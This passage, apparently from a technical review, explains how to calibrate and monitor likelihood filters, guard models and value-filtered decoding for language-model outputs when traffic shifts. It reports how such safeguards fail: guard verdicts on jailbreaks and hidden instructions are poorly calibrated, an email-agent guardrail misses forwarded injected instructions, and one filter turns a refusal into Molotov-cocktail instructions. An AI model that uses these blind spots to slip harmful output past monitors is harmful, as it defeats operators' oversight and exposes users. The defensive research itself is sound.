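If harmless outputs pass the filter four times as often as harmful ones and 10% of the generated text is harmful, the filter releases one harmful output for every 36 harmless ones (1/4 × 1/9). If 40% is harmful, it releases one for every six (1/4 × 2/3). To keep the harmful share of released text at 10%, the operator would then need odds of one to nine, so harmless outputs would have to pass six times as often as harmful ones. Whether a stricter cutoff can achieve that depends on how well the score ranks the text.

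The overall harmful rate has an upper limit, unlike the harmful share. In this example, only 20% of harmful outputs pass, so the overall rate can't exceed 20% even if every output is harmful. An operator who expects at most 40% of outputs to be harmful, and wants an overall rate of at most 10%, can therefore choose a cutoff that passes no more than 25% of harmful outputs. This approach needs a larger calibration set, because only the harmful outputs can be used to estimate their pass rate. If 10% of 1,000 labelled outputs are harmful, the estimate is based on only 100 of them.

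The same arithmetic applies when an operator collects extra harmful examples because they are rare. If half the calibration set is harmful, the filter above has an overall harmful rate of 10% on that set. In traffic with 10% harmful text, the rate would be 2%, so the operator could probably have used a looser cutoff.

Verdict probabilities need a similar correction. Suppose a guard model's scores are well calibrated on data that is half unsafe, so that a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that the text is unsafe. In traffic with 10% unsafe text, the same score means odds of 7 to 27, or a 21% chance that the text is unsafe. Lek and colleagues assume that half of all text is unsafe, which matters for the same reason to anyone who reads their scores as probabilities.

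All these corrections assume that the additional harmful text resembles the earlier harmful text. That is plausible if a site attracts more users who ask the usual dangerous questions, but much less plausible if users have found a new way to ask them.

### More hard questions

A filter can exceed its target when the mix of questions changes, even if it works exactly as before on each kind of question. In this invented example, harm means a wrong answer.

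| Difficulty | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 2% | one third | 17% |
| Medium | 90% | 8% | one third | 33% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | one third | 50% |

The share of wrong answers rises from 8.5% under the old mix to 11.4% under the new one, although every rate within a group is the same. The single cutoff was always too lenient for hard questions, but the easy ones kept the overall error rate down.

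Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard school science questions, then tested on the new mix in the table. As in their other tests, the target was at most 10% errors among the answers. They compared one cutoff for all questions with a separate cutoff for each difficulty level.

The first version of the test measured difficulty by the model's own score, so the hard third was the third with the lowest log-probabilities. This made the test partly circular, because adding hard questions automatically added low scores. A repeat of the test therefore used another model's score to measure difficulty. The table gives the percentage of trials in which errors exceeded the target.

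| Model | Same mix, one cutoff | Own score: one cutoff | Own score: separate cutoffs | Other model's score: one cutoff | Other model's score: separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The problem persists under the second definition, so the circularity alone doesn't explain it. The circularity made the problem look larger for Qwen and smaller for the other two models.

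Under the single cutoff, Qwen's error rate averaged 9.9%, just inside the target, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points between trials. Because the average was so close to the target, 47% of trials missed it, most of them probably by only two or three points. The Clopper–Pearson bound normally provides a safety margin that keeps Qwen's average error at about 7%, but the shift had used up that margin.

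### Separate cutoffs or just fewer answers?

Setting a separate cutoff for each group can limit the overall error rate however the mix of those groups changes. The error rate among all answers is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so if every group stays at or below 10%, the total does too. But the separate cutoffs also made the model answer fewer questions, which lowers errors by itself.

Salem and colleagues therefore repeated their equal-coverage comparison under the new mix, testing a single cutoff against HG-CRC, their method with separate cutoffs. The table shows how often the error rate in the worst-served difficulty group exceeded 10%.

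| Model | Questions answered | Misses in worst group, single cutoff | Misses in worst group, HG-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8% | 8.6% | 5.4% |

The single cutoff failed the worst-served group in 70–96% of trials at its usual, more permissive setting. So for Qwen and Llama, nearly all of the protection again came from answering less often.

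The tie is less surprising because this comparison defined difficulty by ranges of the model's own score. In a related test, no cutoff could bring errors on the hard third below 10%, so the model answered none of it. If the same thing happened here, the separate cutoffs released only the easy third and part of the middle third, as a single stricter cutoff would. The comparison doesn't rule out a larger advantage for separate cutoffs when the groups are defined some other way, such as by the topic of the request.

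The related test used the most extreme change, setting a cutoff on questions of one difficulty level and applying it to another. When the model's own score defined difficulty, a cutoff set on hard questions released no answers to easy ones, although a new cutoff would have let the model answer all of them with 0.8% errors. A cutoff set on easy questions released no answers to hard ones, but only because every hard question scored below the easy range by definition. When another model's score defined difficulty, the easy cutoff did release answers to some hard questions, and 23.3% of those from Qwen were wrong. Calibrating on easy inputs is therefore dangerous, while calibrating on hard inputs is safe but can make a filter useless on easy ones.

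Separate cutoffs also require more labels, because each group needs its own minimum of 29 harmless releases for a 10% target. A Bonferroni correction for three groups raises that minimum to 39 per group. Splitting requests by 57 subjects and three levels of difficulty creates 171 groups, and the correction then raises the minimum to 78 per group, or more than 13,000 harmless releases in total. Salem and colleagues drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration examples and use a broader one instead.

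The operator must also be able to tell which group each new request belongs to. This may be easy for topics, but measuring difficulty may require running a second model. A separate cutoff is useful only if the score ranks text correctly within the group, which it may not do for openly toxic prompts.

### Summaries of unfamiliar text

With unfamiliar inputs, the scale of the scores can shift, the ranking can get worse, or both. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) measured the two effects separately in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Their evidence is now dated, because they used PEGASUS, a summarising model that predates general chatbots, and fine-tuned it only on BBC news articles. Almost anything else was unfamiliar to it, which is not true of a current model with much broader training.

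Ren and colleagues ran the model on BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail news, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. For each source, three people rated 100 summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness and fluency, and the researchers took the median rating. Here, a poor summary counts as the harm. The score was the average log-probability, expressed as perplexity.

The ranking was measured with Kendall's tau, which is the fraction of summary pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the fraction it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

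| Source of text | Average rating | Chance of scoring below a BBC summary | Tau, likelihood alone | Tau, likelihood plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (familiar) | 3.49 | – | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.12 | 42% | 0.186 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 2.25 | 91% | 0.081 | 0.168 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.88 | 85% | 0.068 | 0.237 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.256 means the score orders about 63% of pairs correctly, and 0.068 means about 53%. With 100 summaries, the standard error of tau is roughly 0.07, so the result for dialogues is indistinguishable from chance, and the gap between the BBC and the other news sources may be noise.

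A cutoff set on BBC articles would probably have been too lenient for CNN and Daily Mail articles, because their summaries scored slightly higher than the BBC ones even though people rated them lower. Some of these summaries consisted entirely of the words "All images are copyrighted", the kind of stock phrase that likelihood filters tend to miss.

Most summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues scored low, so a cutoff set on BBC articles would have withheld many of them. That would have protected readers, because most were poor. When Ren and colleagues pooled all four sources, tau was 0.300, higher than on BBC articles alone. The score was useful for identifying sources with mostly poor summaries, but within such a source it hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones. An operator who loosened the cutoff to get more dialogue summaries would therefore have released them almost at random.

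In translation, scores stayed better correlated with quality on unfamiliar text. For an English–French model trained on standard translation data, tau between the scores and BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, was 0.309 on familiar text and ranged from 0.222 on the Koran to 0.389 on legal text. But comparing scores across types of text was still misleading. Translations of computing texts scored higher than familiar ones about two times in three, even though their average quality was lower (0.59 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1).

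The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. Ren and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over each summary to get a vector $\mathbf w$. They then measured how far it lay from the training summaries, relative to summaries of general web text:

$$d(\mathbf w)=(\mathbf w-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf w-\boldsymbol\mu)-(\mathbf w-\boldsymbol\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mathbf w-\boldsymbol\mu_0).$$

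Here $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the training summaries, and $\boldsymbol\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those for the web summaries. A high $d$ means an output is unlike the training data. Adding the percentile rank of $d$ to that of perplexity raised tau over all four sources from 0.300 to 0.415. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes the activations. However, an operator needs access to them, which many commercial services don't provide.

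### A verdict score on new kinds of attack

Recent evidence from guard models shows that scores can rank usefully but be poorly calibrated. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained a second model to predict whether a guard model's decision was right. Their score is the probability of the verdict token for "correct", rescaled so that "correct" and "incorrect" add up to one. It estimates how likely a decision about a text is to be right, not how likely the text itself is.

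They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, attempts to extract information, and harmless text. For each test they trained the second model on 12 of the datasets and evaluated on the one left out. An error is either a missed attack or a false alarm by the guard. The table shows the results for the strongest of three fine-tuned models, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, averaged over the held-out datasets.

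| Guard model | Guard's decisions correct | AUC for right over wrong decisions | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 0.78 | 21% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 0.77 | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 0.73 | 22% |

Scores with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.78 can help an operator choose which decisions to double-check. But with a calibration error above 20 percentage points, a decision given a 90% chance of being right might have only a 70% chance. In that case, 30% of the decisions accepted at a cutoff of 0.9 would be wrong, where the operator expected 10%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank decisions and warn against reading them as accuracy.

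Whether the ranking was useful depended on the model. For Qwen3Guard's decisions, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. Some ranking ability remained after the dataset changed, but the comparison has no matching results on familiar data, so it doesn't show how much was lost.

With the best cutoffs, operators could accept 24–36% of the guards' decisions and have at most 10% of those be wrong. If they accepted every decision, 33–44% would be wrong. These cutoffs come from sorting the held-out decisions and using their labels to find where errors reached 10%. An operator without labels from the new source could sort the decisions the same way but wouldn't know where to set the cutoff.

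Faulkner and colleagues got their most accurate predictions by giving GPT-5.4 instructions and ten worked examples, which improved on trusting the guard by up to 25 percentage points. But the service didn't return token probabilities for these verdicts, so they had no score on which to set a cutoff.

### A cutoff that stayed near its target

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* provides the main evidence that a cutoff can still work when topics change. It set cutoffs on LongFact, which asks for long answers in 38 subject areas, and used them unchanged on FactScore, which asks for biographies. It counted a factual claim as harmful if Wikipedia didn't support it. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.2 and two Qwen3 models, errors stayed broadly near their targets, though less closely than on LongFact.

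This was a harder test than the similarity of the two benchmarks suggests, because mistakes were more common in FactScore's biographies. When the models simply deleted their low-confidence claims, the study's summary measure of error averaged 47 on FactScore and 26 on LongFact. Staying near the target despite such a difference is evidence in favor of a cutoff.

But the score was the model's stated confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100, rather than a log-probability. In a separate comparison, stated confidence worked better than scores built from token probabilities. It might also transfer better, because a rating of 95 is meant to mean the same thing on every topic, whereas a log-probability also depends on how many ways there are to word an answer. The transfer test covered only stated confidence, so this is a guess.

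The filter also differed from a plain likelihood filter, which can only withhold text. It replaced an uncertain claim with a vaguer one in which the model had more confidence. In one biography of the film director George Cukor, it changed the wrong birth date of 4 August 1899 to "the 1890s", which is correct.

Averaging over models may also hide some failures. If one model had a 5% error rate and another had 15%, the average would meet a 10% target, but an operator using the second model would still exceed it.

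### False alarms on new templates

A cutoff can transfer badly even when the new inputs look only slightly different, as happened with a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a classifier that measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the emails the agent has read. The classifier raises an alarm when the overlap is too high, because the reply may be passing on a malicious instruction hidden in one of those emails. The score measures text similarity, not likelihood, but it also depends on a fixed cutoff.

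For each of two models, Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies and set the cutoff so that at most three would trigger an alarm; none did. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, the same cutoffs gave 15 false alarms for gpt-6-luna (8%) and 69 for gpt-6.1-sol (36%). The four task types (acknowledging, quoting, paraphrasing and reusing a template) stayed the same. Only the wording of the requests and the format of the source emails changed, but they changed together, so it's unclear from this test which caused the false alarms.

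The stricter cutoff also caught far fewer harmful replies. Of 19 gpt-6-luna replies that made two later agents carry out the hidden instruction, the classifier caught 11 at its default cutoff and one at the stricter cutoff. Much of the problem comes from the score, because a reply that correctly provides a requested quotation also overlaps heavily with the source.

Standard confidence limits would not have predicted the 36% false-alarm rate on the new templates and formats. For a cutoff fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 192 independent replies would put the false-alarm rate below 1.6% with 95% confidence. But the 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, and replies to the same template tend to resemble each other. Treating each template as a single observation raises the limit to about 12%. That is still far below 36% because the new templates and formats were not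 a random sample from the old ones.

A random split of the labelled data can hide this problem because the calibration and test replies then share templates. In an earlier experiment by Xiao, where the two sets shared templates, the calibrated cutoff produced no false alarms. An operator who expects new topics or formats should hold out whole templates or topics for the final check, as Faulkner and colleagues did with whole datasets.

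## Resetting, monitoring or replacing a cutoff

An operator whose cutoff no longer meets its target can reset it in several ways. The easiest ways need no new labels, but they require stronger assumptions about what has changed.

| Repair | Data needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| New labels alone | Labelled outputs from the new conditions | The new sample resembles future requests |
| Old and new labels pooled | The old labels and some new ones | The old outputs are no safer than the new ones at the same score |
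| Reweighted old labels | Old labels and unlabelled new requests | Each kind of request leads to harm as often as before, at the same scores |
| A separate cutoff per group | Labels for every group, and the group of each new request | Only the mix of the groups changes |
| Same percentile as before | Unlabelled new scores | Each percentile of the scores contains as much harm as before |

### Reweighting the old labels

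Reweighting makes an old example count for more if requests like it have become more common. The weight is the density ratio, the frequency of such requests now divided by their frequency in the calibration set:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},\qquad \hat R(c)=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,h_i\,r_i(c)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if output $i$ is harmful, $r_i(c)$ is 1 if it passes the cutoff $c$, and $\hat R(c)$ estimates the overall harmful rate under the new conditions. One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones, which requires no harm labels.

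Suppose the calibration set has 80 everyday requests and 20 medical ones, and two of each kind end in a harmful release, so the harmful rate is 4%. If medical requests now make up 80% of traffic, each medical example gets a weight of 4 and each everyday one a weight of 0.25. The estimate rises to (4 × 2 + 0.25 × 2)/100 = 8.5%, which is correct if only the mix has changed.

If users also start asking about a new drug, and 20% of medical requests end in a harmful release instead of 10%, the true rate is 16.5%. The estimate stays at 8.5% because the weights depend only on how common each kind of request is. Reweighting couldn't account for legal questions at all, since the old sample has none. Uneven weights also reduce precision, so the 100 labels in this example give roughly the precision of 31 equally weighted ones.

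### How many new labels it takes

Salem and colleagues compared three of these repairs (new labels alone, pooling and reweighting) with keeping the old cutoff when Llama-3.1-8B's questions changed from MMLU-Pro to the easier science questions in ARC Challenge. Harm again means a wrong answer, and the target was at most 10% errors among the answers. The table shows coverage on ARC.

| Labels used to set the cutoff | No new labels | 25 new | 50 new | 100 new | 250 new | 500 new |
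|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Old, reweighted | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| New only | 0% | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Old and new pooled | 29% | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |

With 25 new labels, no cutoff can pass, because a 10% target needs at least 29 error-free answers. The 28% at 50 labels probably averages some splits with a useful cutoff and others with none. By 500 labels, coverage matches what the model achieved when all the calibration data came from ARC.

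Pooling old and new labels works better than using new labels alone when there are 25 or 50 new labels, but worse when there are 100 or more. (Salem and colleagues write that pooling never does better, but their figures contradict this.) The old questions were harder, so errors on them kept the pooled cutoff strict long after there were enough new labels to justify a looser one.

These results give coverage but not the error rate, so they don't directly show that the repaired cutoffs met the target. They probably did, because all the cutoffs apply to the same score on the same questions, and the cutoff that allowed answers to 70% of them was already safe on average. A stricter cutoff keeps only the more confident of those answers.

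Pooling old and new labels can hide a rise in the rate of harmful releases. Suppose an operator has 900 old outputs, of which 5% are harmful releases, and 100 new ones, of which 25% are. The pooled rate is 7%, low enough to pass a 10% target with 1,000 labels, even though the rate in the new traffic is two and a half times the target.

For Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, the old labels gave no coverage on ARC. Both models got more than half of MMLU-Pro wrong, so there was no certified cutoff to transfer. This is a simpler explanation than the larger shift in scores that Salem and colleagues suggest.

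All three repairs also failed between two sets of open-ended questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Coverage was zero even with 500 labels from TriviaQA and none from Natural Questions. The difference between the datasets, which Salem and colleagues blame, can't explain that result because it involves only TriviaQA. Either the models made too many mistakes on TriviaQA, or the score didn't rank the answers well enough. A likelihood score also ranked TriviaQA answers poorly in tests by Gupta and colleagues.

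When new labels work, recalibrating with them can loosen a cutoff as well as tighten it. The reasoning prompt that nearly tripled Qwen's errors had the opposite effect on the other two models, Llama and Gemma, so an operator can't assume that a new prompt will change every model's error rate in the same direction. Under the old cutoffs, fewer than 5% of Llama's and Gemma's answers were wrong, and recalibration raised coverage from 53% to 64% for Llama and from 35% to 46% for Gemma.

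### When some of the labels are wrong

Salem and colleagues also flipped a random share of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B on ARC:

| Wrong labels | Coverage | Average errors among answers | Splits with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

They call this a desirable property, because noisy labels make the filter stricter and not less safe. The reason is that most answers are right, so most random flips turn a right answer into an apparent error. If the true error rate is $e$ and a fraction $\eta$ of labels flip, the observed rate is

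$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta = e+\eta(1-2e).$$

With 7% true errors and 5% flips, the operator sees 11.3% and tightens the cutoff.

One-sided mistakes would do more harm. Qwen got 12.6% of the questions wrong, so if the same 5% of labels were wrong but every mistake marked a wrong answer as correct, about 40% of Qwen's wrong answers in the calibration set would be labeled correct. A cutoff with an apparent error rate of 7% would then have a true rate of nearly 12%, if annotators miss errors equally often at every score.

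Annotators may miss more harmful outputs at high scores, because a fluent mistranslation is easier to overlook than a string of gibberish and is also more likely to pass the filter. The operator can check for this by having a second, more expert annotator relabel a random sample of the outputs above the cutoff that were labeled harmless. Measuring how often two annotators agree is not enough, because both may miss the same errors.

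### The same percentile in eight translation systems

Matching percentiles is the easiest repair. If the old cutoff withheld the lowest-scoring 30% of outputs, the operator sets the new one at the 30th percentile of the new scores. This fully corrects a shift that adds the same amount to every score. With other shifts, it keeps the share of outputs withheld the same, but the amount of harm released can still change.

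In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) translated 1,485 Sinhala sentences into English with eight systems and flagged every translation whose summed log-probability was below the 30th percentile for its system. They also ran a detector that compares each translation with its source and marks invented or altered content. The table shows how the percentile cutoff would perform as a filter for five of the systems.

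| System | Marked by the detector | Withheld by the cutoff | Marked but released | Share of released text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB 600M | 51 | 446 | 23 | 2% |
| M2M-100 1.2B | 129 | 446 | 53 | 5% |
| M2M-100 418M | 253 | 446 | 101 | 10% |
| mT5, fine-tuned | 329 | 446 | 107 | 10% |
| OPUS-MT | 433 | 446 | 196 | 19% |

The cutoff withholds 446 translations from each system, but the number of marked translations it releases varies from 23 to 196. It releases more from OPUS-MT than from NLLB 600M because OPUS-MT produces far more of them. The cutoff withholds 55% of the marked translations from both systems, and 55–67% across all eight. For NLLB 600M, the main drawback is lost output, because 418 of the 446 withheld translations were unmarked.

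Nobody checked these translations for hallucinations by hand, and the detector sometimes marks a legitimate paraphrase, so the true harmful shares could be quite different. Even so, a gap this large makes it unlikely that one percentile would give the same harmful rate for all eight systems.

### What automatic monitoring can miss

An operator also needs to know when a cutoff has stopped working. Saeed and colleagues tested several automatic alarms on streams of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 from a changed source. Most of the alarms used CUSUM, a running total of how far each new value lies beyond its usual level. The total can't fall below zero, and the alarm sounds when it gets too high.

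Another alarm counted how often the model chose each option in each window of 50 inputs and used a chi-squared test to compare these counts with the usual ones. The table gives the percentage of fully changed streams that set off each alarm, first for Qwen3-0.6B and then for Qwen3-4B.

| Quantity monitored | New subjects | Requests that no option fits | Different mix of news topics | False alarms |
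|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 5 |
| Entropy | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Counts of chosen options | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 6 / 10 |

The first three alarms don't detect a change in the mix of topics, because each input looks familiar and the model is as confident as before. The counts revealed the change after about 36 inputs. They also caused false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, although Saeed and colleagues had set the alarm level to allow at most 5%.

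A filter for free text has no list of options to count. The nearest equivalent might be the topics that a classifier assigns to requests, or the share of replies that a guard model calls unsafe. Whichever quantities the operator chooses, each has a blind spot:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | A new scale or unfamiliar inputs | Harmful text that scores like ordinary text |
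| Rejection rate | Scores moving across the cutoff | More harm among the outputs that still pass |
| Mix of topics or verdicts | A change in what users ask | New kinds of harm within a topic |
| Labels on released text | Harm that reaches users | Good text that the filter blocks |
| Labels on withheld text | Good text that the filter blocks | Harm that reaches users |

The rejection rate can even rise while the released text gets worse, as it did with Qwen's reasoning prompt.

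Labeling outputs is the only direct way to measure harm. The labeled sample has to be random, because user complaints come mostly from people who noticed a problem. Suppose a filter releases 60% of its outputs, and an audit finds 8 harmful outputs among 100 released and 30 among 100 withheld. Harmful releases then make up 0.6 × 8% = 4.8% of all requests, and harmful withheld outputs make up 0.4 × 30% = 12%, so about 29% of harmful outputs pass the filter. The filter also blocks harmless outputs for 28% of requests.

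Without labels on withheld text, an operator could work out how to tighten the cutoff but not whether loosening it is safe. The two pass rates also help the operator tell whether harmful text has become more common or has started to score higher.

### A test that allows constant checking

An operator who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running number that starts at 1. For a 10% limit on the overall harmful rate, the operator labels randomly chosen requests one at a time, multiplies the number by 2 if the request led to a harmful release and by 8/9 otherwise, and raises an alarm if the number reaches 20. Withheld outputs get the 8/9 multiplier without anyone reading them.

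If the true rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so on average the number stays the same at each step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. If the true rate is below 10%, the average multiplier is less than 1 and a false alarm is even less likely.

The test detects large failures faster than small ones. It needs roughly 25 labels to detect a true rate of 30%, about 70 for 20%, and around 800 for 15%. At 12%, the test statistic tends to shrink and may never trigger an alarm.

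A long safe period also makes the test slower to detect a new problem. After 200 labels at a true rate of 5%, the test's running number is typically below one in a million, and it has to climb back before the test can raise an alarm. Restarting the test every month solves this, but each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM restarts automatically whenever its total hits zero, so it reacts faster but has no lifetime limit on false alarms.

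### What to do after an alarm

A stricter emergency cutoff can protect users while the operator collects labels. Saeed and colleagues certified one cutoff on familiar data and another on two unfamiliar datasets, and their system switched to the stricter of the two after an alarm. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 10% of the small model's answers were wrong in 44% of streams with this system and 98% with one that never switched. For the larger model, the figures were 84% and 100%. The two systems also used slightly different scores and starting cutoffs, so switching may not explain the whole difference.

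When the small model handled requests to a digital assistant, half of them outside the assistant's listed options, 38% of streams exceeded the limit with switching, compared with 20% without it. But the model answered only about 5% of these requests, or roughly nine per stream, so a single mistake would typically put a stream's error rate above 10%.

Using the stricter cutoff for every input from the start gave the fewest misses overall, with 3 in 27 tests for the small model and 2 in 27 for the larger one, but it lowered the larger model's coverage on shifted data from 60% to 53%. Saeed and colleagues noticed this result only after the experiment and say it needs confirmation, but the approach is attractive for an operator who doubts that an alarm will sound in time.

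Recertification on a small sample had mixed results. Saeed and colleagues set new cutoffs after further training on the new data, using 160 labels per source. On the assistant requests, the small model answered 45% of inputs with a 4.5% error rate, and the larger one answered 67% with a 3.5% error rate. On financial tweets, the small model answered only about 5 inputs in total and got 2 wrong, while the larger one answered about 22 and got 6 wrong. On the original tasks, the small model had an 11.6% error rate, which was above the target. So 160 labels can be enough when the score ranks the new outputs well, but the operator should check the new cutoff on fresh labels.

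### How much a better score could gain

Recalibration can only move the cutoff along the existing ranking. Rabanser and Papernot measure how much a better ranking could add by comparing a classifier with a perfect one, which accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a fraction $a$ of all outputs is harmless and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of accepted outputs may be harmful, the perfect ranking allows a coverage of $a/(1-\alpha)$, up to 100%.

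Applied to the earlier results from Salem and colleagues on ARC, with a 10% limit, the formula gives:

| Model | Correct answers | Coverage with a perfect ranking | Coverage achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% | 97% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 92% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% | 86% | 29% |

Gemma is about five percentage points less accurate than Llama, but its gap to the perfect ranking is more than twice as large. A better score could close much more of this gap than new labels could. New labels might close a little of it, because part of every gap is the safety margin for a small calibration set.

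Rabanser and Papernot trace such gaps to five causes, each with its own remedy. Repeated labels help with ambiguous cases, a stronger model helps with avoidable mistakes, and more validation data helps with sampling error. A shift in the data may require reweighting or further training. Fixing a poor ranking requires a score that uses richer information, such as the model's internal features or the judgments of several models.

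### Steering the text with a safety predictor

Value-filtered decoding replaces the likelihood score with a prediction of safety, and it changes the text while the model is writing instead of withholding it at the end. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value $V_t$ of a partial reply as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the model continues as usual. A small network estimates this value from the generating model's internal activations. At each step:

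1. The model samples a candidate token.
2. The network estimates the value of the reply with that token added.
3. If the value is at least the cutoff $c$, the system keeps the token.
4. Otherwise it samples up to 39 more candidates and takes the first one that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

One model began to give advice on planning a heist when asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. With the filter, it gave tips on appraising and collecting jewellery instead.

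If the values were exact and some token always passed, every reply would have at least probability $c$ of being safe. Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on unnecessary interventions. A safe reply counts as disrupted if the filter would have rejected any of its tokens. If $u$ is the unsafe fraction of unfiltered replies, their bound simplifies to

$$P(\text{disrupted}\mid\text{safe})\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{u}{1-u}.$$

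If 10% of replies are unsafe, a cutoff of 0.3 disrupts at most 4.8% of the safe ones, and a cutoff of 0.5 disrupts at most 11%. The proof uses the odds that a reply will turn out unsafe, $(1-V_t)/V_t$, divided by their starting value. Among replies that end up safe, this ratio behaves like the fair game in the sequential test, so Ville's inequality limits how often it gets large.

Neither guarantee holds when the value estimates contain errors, as real estimates do. Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit on disruption with conformal risk control. They take a sample of safe replies, record the lowest estimated value within each one, and choose the highest cutoff that disrupts few enough of them. With 860 safe replies and a 5% limit, the cutoff may disrupt at most 42 of them.

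Calibrating the value filter limits how often it interferes with safe text but does not limit the rate of harmful text, whereas calibrating a likelihood filter limits harm and lets coverage fall as far as necessary. This guarantee for safe text holds even when the value estimate is poor, but the cutoff must then be lower, so the filter removes less harm.

The method reduced harm in tests on three sets of requests, many of them dangerous. A language model judged whether each reply encouraged or explained harmful behaviour, or contained abuse.

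| Request set | Permitted disruption of safe replies | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, value filter | Unsafe, controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 45% | 16% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 24% | 6.5% | 20.5% |
| BeaverTails | 65% | 14% | 7.5% | 11.5% |

Controlled decoding uses the same value estimates as the value filter to make safer tokens more likely, without banning any. The filter did better than controlled decoding on all three sets, but its settings allowed it to disrupt 45–85% of safe replies. A disrupted reply can still be good, and in other tests the filtered replies stayed closer to the originals than replies from competing methods did. An operator who wants to leave 95% of safe replies untouched will probably get a smaller reduction in harm.

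The same judge also labeled the value network's training data, so the network was trained to match the judgments used to evaluate it. The judge agreed with the researchers on 91.4% of a balanced sample. The filter can also turn a safe reply into an unsafe one. In one case, a model that would have refused to explain Molotov cocktails began to describe how one is made after the filter changed the wording of its reply.

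Value filtering also needs recalibration. The network takes one model's activations as input, so a new model needs a new network. The original training used 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 replies each, and the judge labelled every reply. As with a likelihood cutoff, the guarantee on safe replies depends on future safe replies resembling the calibration sample.

### Keep, combine or replace

The decision should depend on new labelled outputs, separated by type of harm:

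- Keep the likelihood filter if harm still falls as the score rises, and a new cutoff leaves enough coverage to be useful.
- Add a second check if some harmful text scores well, and withhold an output when either check fails. Requiring both to fail can lose most of the benefit, as Guerreiro and colleagues found. In the Sinhala study, adding the detector to the percentile cutoff would withhold 23 more translations from NLLB 600M and 196 more from OPUS-MT.
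- Drop the likelihood score if the second check does as well alone. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tuned a combination of their detector, a measure of similarity in meaning and log-probability, log-probability got a weight of zero. The test used artificial errors of the kind the detector had trained on, so the result may differ for natural ones.
- Replace the score with a guard model's verdict if serious harm scores as high as harmless text.
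- Consider value filtering if users need a reply to nearly every request and the operator has access to the model's activations. The operator should still measure the harmful rate on labelled samples, because the method's guarantee doesn't cover it.
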